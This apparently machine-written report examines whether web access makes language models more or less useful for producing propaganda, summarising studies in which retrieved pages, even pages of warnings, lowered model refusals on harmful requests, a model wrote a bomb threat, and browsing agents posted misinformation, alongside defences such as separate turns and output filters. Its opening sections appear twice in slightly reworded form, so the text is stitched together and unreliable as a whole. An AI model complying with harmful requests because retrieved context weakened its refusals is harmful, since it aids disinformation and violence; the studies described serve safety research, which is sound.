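# How web access changes the use of language models for propaganda and fabrication

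## What web access adds to a language model, and why its effect on propaganda is disputed

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, following patterns in the large body of text on which its developers trained it. That text stops at a certain date, so the model lacks information about later events, and it retains much of what happened earlier only approximately. Web access means giving a model live or stored web pages while it answers, which partly fills both gaps. Every major provider now offers it, as Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

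People who want to publish falsehoods can use web access too. An invented story about a disease outbreak is more convincing if it names the real hospital and health minister and includes a working link. But if the model retrieves the health ministry's page and it reports no outbreak, the model may refuse the request, and anyone who follows the link can see that the page contradicts the story. Which effect is larger is disputed.

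### What is missing without the web

Without web access, a language model most obviously lacks recent information. Its reliable knowledge ends at a date developers call the knowledge cutoff. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's product page for one of its large models, gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and a cutoff in June. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives its cutoff as April 30. So even new models start two to four months behind, and they fall further behind the longer they stay on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's September comparison, had a cutoff of February 2025.

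Propaganda tends to follow the news, so a model that lacks recent information is less useful for producing it. But a propagandist can paste that morning's reports into the request by hand, and web access saves them that work.

Exact details are harder to supply from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models without web search on 69 passages from published biomedical papers. Each passage had one reference removed, and the models were asked to supply it in full. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. Only 14.9% were correct in every detail, including the list of authors. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% of their references invented and 31.8% fully correct. Even when the paper existed, the models often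 gave the right first author and made up the rest.

Those errors are a nuisance for a propagandist, because an invented reference is about the easiest thing to catch in a false article. Web access reduces the problem but does not remove it. Rao and colleagues collected links that search-equipped models and research agents had given in their answers. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed, since they were dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, held no copy. These figures cover web links from models of 2024 and 2025, so the difference between them and the earlier figures does not measure the effect of web access. Rao and colleagues also gave three models a small tool for testing links, which would be useful to propagandists as well as honest writers, and the share of links that the tool confirmed as broken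 fell below 1%.

### How a model answers with retrieved pages

Retrieval means finding documents and putting their text in the model's input before it writes. Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool* gives the example of a user asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model first writes a search query, "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers then run the search and return pages, including Shannon's Wikipedia entry, and the text of those pages is added to the model's input alongside the question. Finally, the model writes its answer, with a citation for the sentence that gives the date. This cycle can repeat within one answer. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several subjects can take ten or more.

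The pages affect the model's output only as part of its input, alongside the user's instructions. The model is not retrained and generates text as usual. The same pages can supply facts for an accurate summary or, if the user requests a false article and the model complies, names, dates and places for that article.

A model with web access may not use it. Anthropic lists recent events and current statistics among the topics that trigger a search, and creative writing among the tasks the model handles directly. A request for an invented news story could fit either category. Users can ask for a search, and developers can adjust how readily the model searches, but an experimenter who only switches the tool on has not shown that the model retrieved any pages.

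The other complication concerns grounding, which means tying what a model writes to retrieved sources, usually with citations. According to Google's documentation, its search tool returns each answer with a table that links each stretch of text to the web pages behind it. But a citation is weaker evidence of grounding than it appears. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models by altering the retrieved passages so that they no longer contained the answer a model had given. A model that still gave the old answer must have produced it from memory. The four larger models in the test, all small by commercial standards, attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of such answers, even though the cited source now stated something else. They cited sources about as often when they had used the passages. The samples were modest (35 to 70 answers per model), but even a few such cases show that a citation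 doesn't prove the model used the source.

### Search, deep research and browsing

"Web access" covers systems that differ a good deal in what they could do for a propagandist.

A model with search looks things up while writing an ordinary answer, whereas a deep research agent plans a question, searches in many steps and writes a long cited report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the agent's work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing up. *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research among the main examples, and describes how Claude Research bases each search on what the last one found. In data from Rao and colleagues, the two deep research agents gave about 41 and 113 links per question, compared with 3 to 24 for the models with plain search. The agent that gave the most links also had the highest share that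 were apparently invented, at 13.3%. The other agent's share was 3.5%, which matched or beat most of the plain-search models.

A browsing agent operates websites itself. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) contrasts retrieval through a search interface, which is fast and efficient, with agents that run a real browser. The browsing agent of Manus, a commercial product, opens tabs, clicks through results, scrolls, fills in forms and downloads files. An agent that can fill in a form can in principle post a comment or register an account, so it could help spread a text as well as write it. OpenAI lists web search and computer use as separate tools for GPT-6 Astra, and the distinction is also useful when considering misuse.

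### Three problems that are easy to confuse

A language model may produce a false text with real-looking citations because a user asked for one, or because it made an error when the user wanted the truth. It may also answer an honest user's question with false claims from web pages that a propagandist planted for models to find.

The literature does not always distinguish deliberate falsehoods from unintended ones. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by whether the model is attacker, defender or victim, and treats the poisoning of evidence as a kind of attack in its own right. This classification is sensible, but the paper defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent", and intent is what matters when judging web access.

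Web access mostly helps a user who asks an honest question, because the model can draw on something better than memory. It also largely creates the danger of planted pages, since a model that reads no pages while answering can repeat a planted claim only if the claim was in its training material. Its effect on deliberate misuse is unclear, because the user is trying to defeat whatever good the sources might do. Findings about one of these cases do not carry over to the others. A study showing that search makes answers to honest medical questions more accurate is little evidence of what happens when a user asks for a false medical article and intends to publish it.

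Deliberate misuse, the main subject here, has two common forms, which *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls fabrication and rewriting. In fabrication the model writes a false article from a topic alone, while in rewriting it turns a true article into a misleading one.

### Two hypotheses

The credibility hypothesis, as it may be called, is that web access makes falsehoods more believable. Real citations lend authority, local detail suggests a reporter on the spot, and current information lets a false story appear while an event is still confusing and few reliable pages cover it. This can work even if few readers click the links. Google advertises citations to developers as a way to "build user trust", and that kind of trust depends as much on how a page looks as on what it says.

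The best support for this view comes from Huang and colleagues, who had seven leading models produce 5,880 false or misleading articles by seven methods and rated how hard each would be to check. Some fabricated claims cited real institutions and government agencies, and a fact-checking agent with web search could not settle them without an expert or unpublished data. Checking an article with such an agent cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. However, the study did not compare models that had web access with models that lacked it, and a model can produce the name of a well-known agency from memory. The study shows that models can produce false articles that are difficult and expensive to check, but it doesn't establish whether web search leads them to produce more.

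The rival view, the checking hypothesis, is that web access gives the model grounds to object and gives everyone else something to test. Khan, Dogan and colleagues give the clearest example of the first effect in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026). They asked models to write articles on false claims that had circulated in eight regions of the world. They then added a step before the writing, in which the system ran a search, retrieved five documents and judged whether they supported the claim. If they did not, the system steered the model towards refusal. This cut the number of false articles produced by up to 53%, though the effect varied across languages and regions. The system also refused many requests for articles about true claims, because the five documents often failed to confirm them.

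Khan and colleagues filtered out unreliable sites and required a check, so I would not read their result as a measure of what happens when a chatbot can simply search the web. A propagandist would do neither, and might well use search to find vivid details for a story already decided on.

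## What web access adds to a language model, and why its effect on propaganda is disputed

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, following patterns in the large body of text it was trained on. It lacks information about anything that happened after that text was collected, and it retains much of the earlier information only approximately. Web access, meaning any arrangement that gives a model live or stored web pages while it answers, partly makes up for both limitations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, describe web access as standard across the major providers.

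People who want to publish falsehoods can use web access too. An invented story about a disease outbreak is more convincing if it names the real hospital and health minister and includes a working link. But if the model retrieves a page from the health ministry that reports no outbreak, it has a reason to refuse, and anyone who follows the link can see that it doesn't support the story. There is disagreement about which effect is larger.

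### What a model lacks without the web

Most obviously, web access gives a model recent information. Without it, a model's reliable knowledge ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company released that large model on September 1, 2026, with a cutoff in June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), with a cutoff of April 30 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Both models were therefore two to four months out of date at release, and a model falls further behind for as long as it stays on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's September comparison, had a cutoff of February 2025.

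Propaganda tends to follow the news, so it matters that a model without web access doesn't know about recent events. This is less of a barrier than it looks, because a propagandist can paste the morning's reports into the request by hand, though web access saves them that work.

Exact details are harder for a language model to supply from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply it in full. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. Only 14.9% were entirely correct, including the list of authors. The five models released in 2026 did better: 35.3% of their answers named a paper that could not be found, and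 31.8% were entirely correct. Even when the paper existed, the models often gave the right first author and made up the rest.

Those errors are a nuisance for a propagandist, because an invented reference is among the easiest things to catch in a false article. Web access reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao and colleagues tested the links that search-equipped models and research agents had given in their answers. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. These figures cover web links from 2024 and 2025 models, so comparing them with the earlier figures doesn't isolate the effect of web access. When the team gave three models a small tool for testing links, the share of dead ones fell below 1%, and such a tool would be useful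 to propagandists too.

### How a model answers with retrieved pages

Retrieval means finding documents and putting their text in the model's input before it writes. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of technical documentation, gives the example of a user asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model writes a search query, "claude shannon birth date". The company's servers run the search and return pages, including Shannon's Wikipedia entry. The text of those pages is added to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer, citing a source for the date. This cycle can repeat within one answer. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several subjects can take ten or more.

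The web pages affect the output only through the model's input, where they appear alongside the user's instructions. The model isn't retrained, and it generates text from this input in the ordinary way. The pages can therefore supply facts for an accurate summary or, if the user asks for a false article and the model complies, names, dates and places to include in it.

A model with web access may also not use it. Anthropic lists recent events and current statistics among the topics that trigger a search, and creative writing among the tasks the model handles without one. The model could plausibly treat a request for an invented news story as either. Users can ask for a search, and developers can adjust how readily the model searches, but an experimenter who only turns the tool on has not shown that the model retrieved any pages.

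Grounding means tying what a model writes to retrieved sources, usually with citations. According to Google's documentation, its search tool returns each answer with records that link stretches of the text to the web pages that support them. A citation is weaker evidence of grounding than it appears. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the retrieved passages so that they no longer contained the answer a model had given. A model that still gave the old answer must have produced it from memory. The four larger models tested, all small by commercial standards, attached citations to between 89% and 100% of such answers, even though the cited passages now stated something else. They cited passages about as often when they had used them. The samples are small, at 35 to 70 such answers per model, but they are enough to show that a model can cite a passage it did not use.

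### Search, deep research and browsing

"Web access" covers systems that differ a good deal in what they could do for a propagandist.

A model with search looks things up while answering, whereas a deep research agent plans how to approach a question, searches in many steps and writes a long cited report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the agent's work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing up. *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research among the main examples. In the data of Rao and colleagues, the two deep research agents gave about 41 and 113 links per question, while the models with plain search gave between 3 and 24. The agent that gave 113 links had the highest share of apparently invented links, at 13.3%, but the other agent's share was 3.5%, lower than that of six of the eight simpler systems.

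A browsing agent operates websites itself. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) contrasts retrieval through a search interface, which is quick and efficient, with agents that run a real browser. The browsing agent of Manus, a commercial product, opens tabs, clicks through results, scrolls, fills in forms and downloads files. An agent that can fill in a form can in principle post a comment or register an account, so it could help spread a text as well as write it. OpenAI lists web search and computer use as separate tools for GPT-6 Astra, and the distinction is useful when considering misuse.

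### Three problems that are easy to confuse

A false text with real-looking citations can come about in different ways. A user may ask for a falsehood, or the model may make a mistake when the user wants the truth. A propagandist may also plant pages on the web for models to find, so that an honest user's question brings back the propagandist's answer.

The literature does not always keep these apart. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by the model's role, as attacker, defender or victim, and treats the poisoning of evidence as a separate kind of attack. This classification is sensible, but the paper defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent", and the user's intent matters a great deal in judging web access.

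Web access mostly helps users who ask honest questions, because the model can draw on sources that are better than its memory. Retrieval also largely creates the danger of planted pages, since a model that reads no pages while answering can repeat a planted claim only if the claim was in its training material. It is unclear whether web access helps or harms when the misuse is deliberate, because the user is trying to defeat whatever good the sources might do. Findings about one kind of use do not easily carry over to another. For example, proof that search makes answers to honest medical questions more accurate would be poor evidence about a user who asks for a false medical article and means to publish it.

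Deliberate misuse, the main subject here, has two common forms, which *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls fabrication and rewriting. In fabrication, the model writes a false article from a topic alone. In rewriting, it turns a true article into a misleading one.

### The two hypotheses

The credibility hypothesis, as this report calls it, is that web access makes falsehoods more believable. Real citations make a false story look authoritative, local details suggest that a reporter was there, and up-to-date information lets the story appear while an event is still confusing and few reliable pages cover it. Readers don't have to click on anything for this to work. Google advertises citations to developers as a way to "build user trust", and a reader can trust a page with citations just because of how it looks.

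The best support for this view comes from Huang and colleagues, who had seven leading models produce 5,880 false or misleading articles by seven methods and rated how hard each would be to check. Some fabricated claims cited real institutions and government agencies, and a fact-checking agent with web search could not settle them without an expert or unpublished data. Checking an article with such an agent cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. However, the experiment did not compare models with and without web access, so it does not show whether search makes such articles more common. A model can also name a well-known agency from memory.

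The rival view, the checking hypothesis, is that web access gives the model grounds to object and gives everyone else something to check. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, offer the clearest evidence for the first effect. They asked models to write articles on false claims that had circulated in eight world regions. They then added a step before the writing, in which the system searched the web, retrieved five documents and judged whether they supported the claim. If the documents contradicted it, the system steered the model towards refusal. This cut the production of false articles by up to 53%. However, the system also refused many requests for articles about true claims, because the documents often failed to confirm them, and its effectiveness varied across languages and regions.

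The setup Khan and colleagues used differs considerably from a chatbot that can only search the web, because they also filtered out unreliable sites and required a check. A propagandist would do neither, and might well use search only to find vivid details for the story.

Links help people and programs check a text, because they can test whether a link opens and whether a quotation appears on the page. The link-testing tool by Rao and colleagues is 83 lines of code. A false article that a model writes from memory is likely to contain invented references, which a script can find in seconds. With web access, more of the references are real and pass the script, so somebody has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. Topaz and colleagues automated much of the work of establishing whether a paper existed, but left experts to judge whether it supported the passage. Real sources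 may therefore replace a quick test with a better one that takes more work.

Some researchers hold both views. The impact statement of *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says that retrieval reduces errors but could also yield "more convincing misinformation", though only if the document collection is untrustworthy. That risk is closer to the problem of planted pages. *RADAR* (2026) uses retrieval on both sides, pitting a generator that retrieves text for realism against a fake-news detector that retrieves evidence.

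### A simple accounting

The following accounting is this reference's own and comes from no study. Suppose that a user asks a model for a false text. The harm to expect from that one request is proportional to

c × (1 − d) × b

where c is the chance that the model complies, d the chance that a person or program catches the text before anyone reads it, and b the chance that a reader then believes it.

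Changes in the three factors can nearly cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without web access c, d and b are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.050. With web access, the model refuses a little more often, checkers catch a little more, and readers find what gets through more believable. If the values become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the harm is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.048. A researcher who measured only belief would report a 50% rise, and one who measured only compliance would report a 20% fall, although the harm fell by only 4%. If b were 0.32 instead of 0.30, web access would slightly increase the harm.

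Huang and colleagues found evidence that these factors can vary separately. Methods with similar success in getting an article out of a model produced articles that differed markedly in how hard they appeared to be to fact-check, so d cannot be inferred from c. Their score similarly multiplies the rate of usable, unrefused articles by the articles' average rating, but they did not measure whether readers believed the articles.

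The formula leaves out how many requests people make and how many readers each text reaches. Both affect total harm, and here agents could matter more than citations do. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, argue that autonomous agents are making computing power, rather than human labour, the limit on a disinformation campaign. An experiment that shows readers a random sample of texts could also understate b, because b refers only to the texts that get past the checkers, and those may well be the more convincing ones.

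Evidence on c comes from giving the same model the same harmful requests with and without web access, and from audits of public chatbots in which the auditors write as a propagandist would. Tests of human or automated fact-checkers provide evidence on d, and experiments with readers provide evidence on b. Analyses of the texts themselves, such as counts of the citations and named institutions in an article, provide only indirect evidence on b and d because they don't measure how readers and fact-checkers respond. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, can provide evidence on all three factors. So can reports of real influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion. These reports also give some idea of who uses these tools and how much, but there is no version of the same campaign without web access to compare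 with.

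## Controlled comparisons: whether the same model refuses less when it has web access

The chance that a model complies is the easiest of those three factors to measure. Since 2025, several teams have measured it by comparing a model with and without retrieved pages, and each found at least one setup in which retrieval made the model refuse less or answer more harmfully. The effect is large for many small open models but slight for some commercial ones. Requests for propaganda make up only a small part of the tests.

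### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, makes a model safer, as it might if the model relies on a reputable source instead of its training data. Eleven models each answered 5,592 harmful questions three times: from memory, from five paragraphs of English Wikipedia with instructions to use nothing else, and from the same paragraphs plus memory. A keyword search chose the paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the answers.

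Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers once they had the Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions from memory and 9.2% with Wikipedia. GPT-4o went from 3.6% to roughly 13%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.3% to roughly 1%. (The 13% and 1% figures combine the separate rates that An and colleagues give for safe and unsafe documents.) Letting the models also use their memory made almost no difference.

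An and colleagues considered three possible causes and found that all three played a part: the documents, the model's own safety training, and its skill at working from documents.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, 81.8% of which it gave when the retrieved documents were safe. It gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time when the documents contained a harmful answer and 7.9% of the time when they were safe, but safe documents were much more common. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, mostly about malware.

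Safety training still mattered, since the models that were safest when answering from memory mostly remained the safest with Wikipedia. Gemma-7B's unsafe answers hardly increased, but this was because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it was given, often answering that the documents contained nothing relevant. A model that struggles to find information in documents will look safe on this kind of test.

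An and colleagues read a sample of cases in which safe documents led to unsafe answers, and found that the model sometimes used a document for a purpose it wasn't written for. One document explained why people deny climate change and how to answer them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful material from memory that it had withheld when asked the same question without documents. They suspect, but did not test, that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked on their own, and that a request to synthesise sources looks too different to trigger the refusal.

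However, they also found that text they had tuned to overcome a model's refusals when the input contained no documents mostly stopped working once documents were added. Retrieval can therefore disrupt attacks on a model as well as its defences.

### From Wikipedia to the open web

Wikipedia is much tamer than the open web, and a keyword search is simpler than an agent that writes its own queries. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared no retrieval, Wikipedia and the open web, using four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. It also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, which other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse.

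Two of their benchmarks concern harmful requests. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts, and the other benchmark consists of 250 harmful tasks that Tur, Meade and colleagues wrote for *SAFEARENA* (2025), a test of browsing agents. On XSTest, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of requests without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia, and 85% or 89% with the open web, depending on which agent software ran the search. On the SafeArena tasks, it refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the open web.

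The margins of error on the SafeArena figures are 8 to 10 percentage points, so the drop from 75% to 63% would be weak evidence by itself. The result is convincing because all five models refused less on both benchmarks with every kind of retrieval, unless the researchers added safety reminders. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell the most on the SafeArena tasks, from 86% to 47% with one of the web agents, which is about the same as its uncensored version's rate without retrieval.

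Yu and colleagues' figures look to me like a single drop in refusals, most of it when the model gains access to Wikipedia, although the team describes a steady decline as access widens. On XSTest, Llama 3.2-3B refused 98% of requests without retrieval, 86% with Wikipedia and 88% with the open web. A follow-up test on that model supports this reading. One retrieved Wikipedia document lowered its refusals noticeably, while four rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered them only a little further. Making the search about three times as accurate did not restore them. An and colleagues found that unsafe answers increased with the number of documents, so the two teams disagree about how much additional documents matter, but they agree that a single document has an effect.

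The cause of the drop in refusals is harder to establish, because adding retrieval changes more than the information a model has. An agent also has instructions to search, fetch and summarise, which Yu and colleagues suggest may lead the model to treat a harmful request as a job to finish. If so, part of the drop comes from the software around the model rather than from the web.

A reply can be safe without being a refusal. The team also had a judge model rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 5. On XSTest, GPT-4o-mini's average fell only from 4.93 to between 4.73 and 4.78 with the web agents, although its refusals fell by 7 to 11 points. On the SafeArena tasks, the average fell further, from 4.59 to about 4.0.

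Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest refused 82% of the SafeArena tasks without retrieval and 24% with Wikipedia. The largest, which has 27 times as many parameters, refused 91% and 70%. That is still a substantial drop, but the difference between the two models suggests that results from small models overstate how much retrieval would reduce a flagship model's refusals.

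### What a page of warnings does

In Yu and colleagues' web agents, the query, the page and the time it was fetched could all differ between requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) removed most of that variation in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* by choosing the page themselves. For their framework, AgentREVEAL, they took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and gathered 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. A model rated each page's stance on a five-point scale, from opposing the act to supplying exactly what the request asks for.

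They then tested eight open models under four conditions, using a stored copy of each page so that its text stayed the same. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What happens | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The model receives only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Inline | The request arrives with the page's text pasted in | 2.47 |
| Agent | The request arrives with a link, and the model fetches the page before answering | 2.66 |
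| DEFER | The model fetches the page in one turn and receives the harmful request in the next | 2.44 |

Most of the increase comes from having the text at all, as the comparison between Control and Inline shows. Having the model fetch the page itself adds another 0.19 points. If a score of 3 or more counts as compliance, the models complied with 28.7% of requests in the Control condition and 47.1% in the Agent condition.

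Surprisingly, pages that argue against the act, through safety warnings, disclaimers or counterarguments, raised the mean score in the Agent condition to 2.25, from 1.80 without any page. This 25% increase is in the score, which is on a scale that starts at 1, and not in the number of requests the models fulfilled. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable for five. Pages on unrelated subjects had no such effect, with a mean score of 1.72, slightly below the Control condition.

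Nawal and colleagues say this happens because a page warning against something still has to discuss it, and the discussion brings out related material in the model's memory. In one case, the page was a fire-safety guide to handling bomb threats that covered only evacuation and reporting. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one when the guide was in its input.

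They tested this explanation on two Qwen models. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers did not occur on the page, so the models were not simply copying. They also measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with words typical of a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 83% without a page and 18% with a page of warnings. It rose to 65% when GPT-4o rewrote the page to remove the vocabulary of the harmful subject but keep the disapproving tone. With an unrelated page, it was 77%. This is good evidence that the page's subject matters more than its tone, though it comes from a single model family and from 50 requests per model that had already shown the effect.

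Six commercial models shifted in the same direction, but most shifted less. Excluding copyright requests, which behaved differently, pages of warnings raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two of Google's Gemini Flash models.

In all of these comparisons the user supplies the link, but an ordinary chatbot might not search at all. Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models the harmful requests, an instruction to consult the web and an optional tool for fetching pages. Qwen2.5-3B used the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. None of the five commercial models used it for more than about a quarter. Switching on web access should therefore change the commercial models' behaviour less than giving them a page does. This offers little protection against propaganda,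 because users can paste in a link without any skill.

### When the page contains the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) is a benchmark that distinguishes between giving a model a page that contains the answer to a harmful question and giving it pages that only cover the same topic. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article containing the harmful answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. Three automated judges voted on whether each response was unsafe.

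All five models gave the most unsafe responses when they were given an article containing the answer. The share of responses that conveyed the harmful information correctly, measured separately, rose from 15.9% without documents to 82.9% with the article for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 10.4% to 41.0% for Microsoft's more cautious Phi-4.

Articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer had much less effect. Three models gave about as many unsafe responses as without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and only Qwen2.5-7B became clearly less safe. Random articles produced the safest behaviour, so a long input alone does not cause the problem.

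This result and the finding about warning pages agree more than the two studies' headline results suggest. Of the three models tested in both studies, Qwen2.5-7B was strongly affected each time, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B were affected slightly or not at all. Half of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which raises their average. The instructions also differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer only from the documents, which makes it easy for a model to decline when the documents lack the answer.

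Many models chose that option. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated refusals in which the model objected to the request from those in which it only reported that the documents lacked the information. The second kind became more common as the documents became less relevant. Counting both kinds as caution would be misleading, because a user can overcome the second by finding a better document.

### Willing to help, and able to

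Deep research agents combine web access with other features, such as assigned roles, long inputs and many steps of work. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these features. They added the parts of a research agent one at a time to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, while testing it on 313 harmful prompts. They measured the share of prompts with which the model complied, as judged by another model, and a harm score that also takes into account technical detail and practical usefulness.

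With a prompt that assigned the model a research role but gave it no web access, compliance was 16% and the harm score was 1.70. Adding web access raised these figures only to 19% and 1.99. Long worked examples brought compliance to 23% and left the harm score about the same. The complete multi-step agent reached 42% compliance and a harm score of 2.31.

The bare model's compliance rate is less clear. In this comparison, Chen and colleagues list it as 7% according to the judge, but elsewhere they report 0% for the same model, prompts and measure. There, 7% is the share of replies that contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The 7% in this comparison therefore probably comes from the phrase count. If so, the judge's figure for the bare model should be 0%.

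They also ran the test in reverse, removing retrieval from the complete agent. Its harm score fell from 2.31 to 1.71, but its compliance hardly changed. In this system, then, web access mostly gave the model better material, while the multi-step work contributed most to its compliance. The distinction matters for propaganda too, because a study that counts only refusals would miss any improvement in the articles a compliant model writes.

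Chen and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with GPT-5.4, a much stronger commercial model. Its compliance rose from 0% to 10%, while QwQ-32B's rose from 0% to 42%. GPT-5.4's harm score rose from 1.69 to 1.99. The starting score is odd, because GPT-5.4 was judged to have complied with nothing, and QwQ-32B scored only 0.01 when it refused. The harm score evidently measures something besides compliance, so I would put more weight on the compliance figures when comparing the two models.

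### Separate turns, filters and reminders

The DEFER condition in AgentREVEAL is also a defence. Nawal and colleagues argue that once a model has fetched a page because of a harmful request, it has begun to carry the request out and is less likely to stop. They call this commitment bias. In DEFER, the user first asks only for the page and makes the harmful request in the next turn. The harm score was lower in DEFER than in the Agent condition for seven of the eight open models, and the average across all eight was 0.22 points lower.

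An extra turn might help by giving the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers put a harmless greeting before the usual combined request, which produced only about a third of the improvement. Adding more turns between the page and the request helped little more. Separating the page from the request didn't make the models less useful. Their accuracy on trivia questions rose from 68.5% to 85.0%, perhaps because they could read the page before having to answer.

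Even with DEFER, the open models were on average more harmful than with no page, and DeepSeek-V3 became more harmful with DEFER than without it. A company could build the separation into its chatbot, but a propagandist running an open model has no reason to adopt it.

Filtering the pages did not work well. Llama Guard flagged only 39.4% of the pages that supplied what the request asked for, and it also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the act. Replacing each page with a summary removed about a third of the increase in harm, and giving the model only the most relevant excerpts removed hardly any. Both methods preserve the subject of the page, and the subject seems to cause the increase.

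Filtering the finished answers worked much better, cutting compliance in the Agent condition from 46.4% to 5.1%, close to the 3.6% that remained when the same filter ran without retrieval. However, the filter's false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, about three times the rate without retrieval.

Nawal and colleagues also had the filter read the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. It flagged 97.1% when it read only the request, so adding the page did not improve detection. When the researchers kept the same pages but replaced the harmful requests with a neutral request to summarise the page, the filter flagged 35.0%.

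That last result is worrying because a request to rewrite a true article misleadingly can look like ordinary editing, so a filter that relies on requests being openly harmful may miss it. None of the experiments here tested this directly.

Yu and colleagues instead tried safety reminders, telling the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. On the SafeArena tasks, the reminders raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals from 57% to 73% with one web agent, nearly the 75% it had without retrieval, but only from 63% to 68% with the other. On XSTest with Wikipedia, the reminder lowered refusals from 85% to 76%. Reminders are easy to add and often help, but their effects here were too uneven to rely on.

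### Agents that can post

SafeArena tests browsing agents on working copies of four kinds of site: a forum like Reddit, an online shop, a platform for sharing code and a system for managing a shop. Tur and colleagues added forums on politics and Covid-19 to support harmful tasks. Misinformation is one of five types of harm in the test, alongside bias, cybercrime, illegal activity and harassment. SafeArena defines misinformation as removing or altering truthful information, or knowingly spreading falsehoods to deceive.

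In the misinformation example, the user has already written the false comment, a racist claim about genetics, and the agent only has to post it as a reply. Tasks like this measure whether the agent will distribute propaganda, not whether web access makes the text more convincing.

Tur and colleagues sort the outcomes into four levels: the agent refuses at once, refuses after starting, tries and fails, or completes the task. Across all five types of harm, GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks and Qwen2-VL-72B completed 27.3%. GPT-4o attempted or completed 68.7%, so it refused about 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted or completed 36.0% and refused about 64%.

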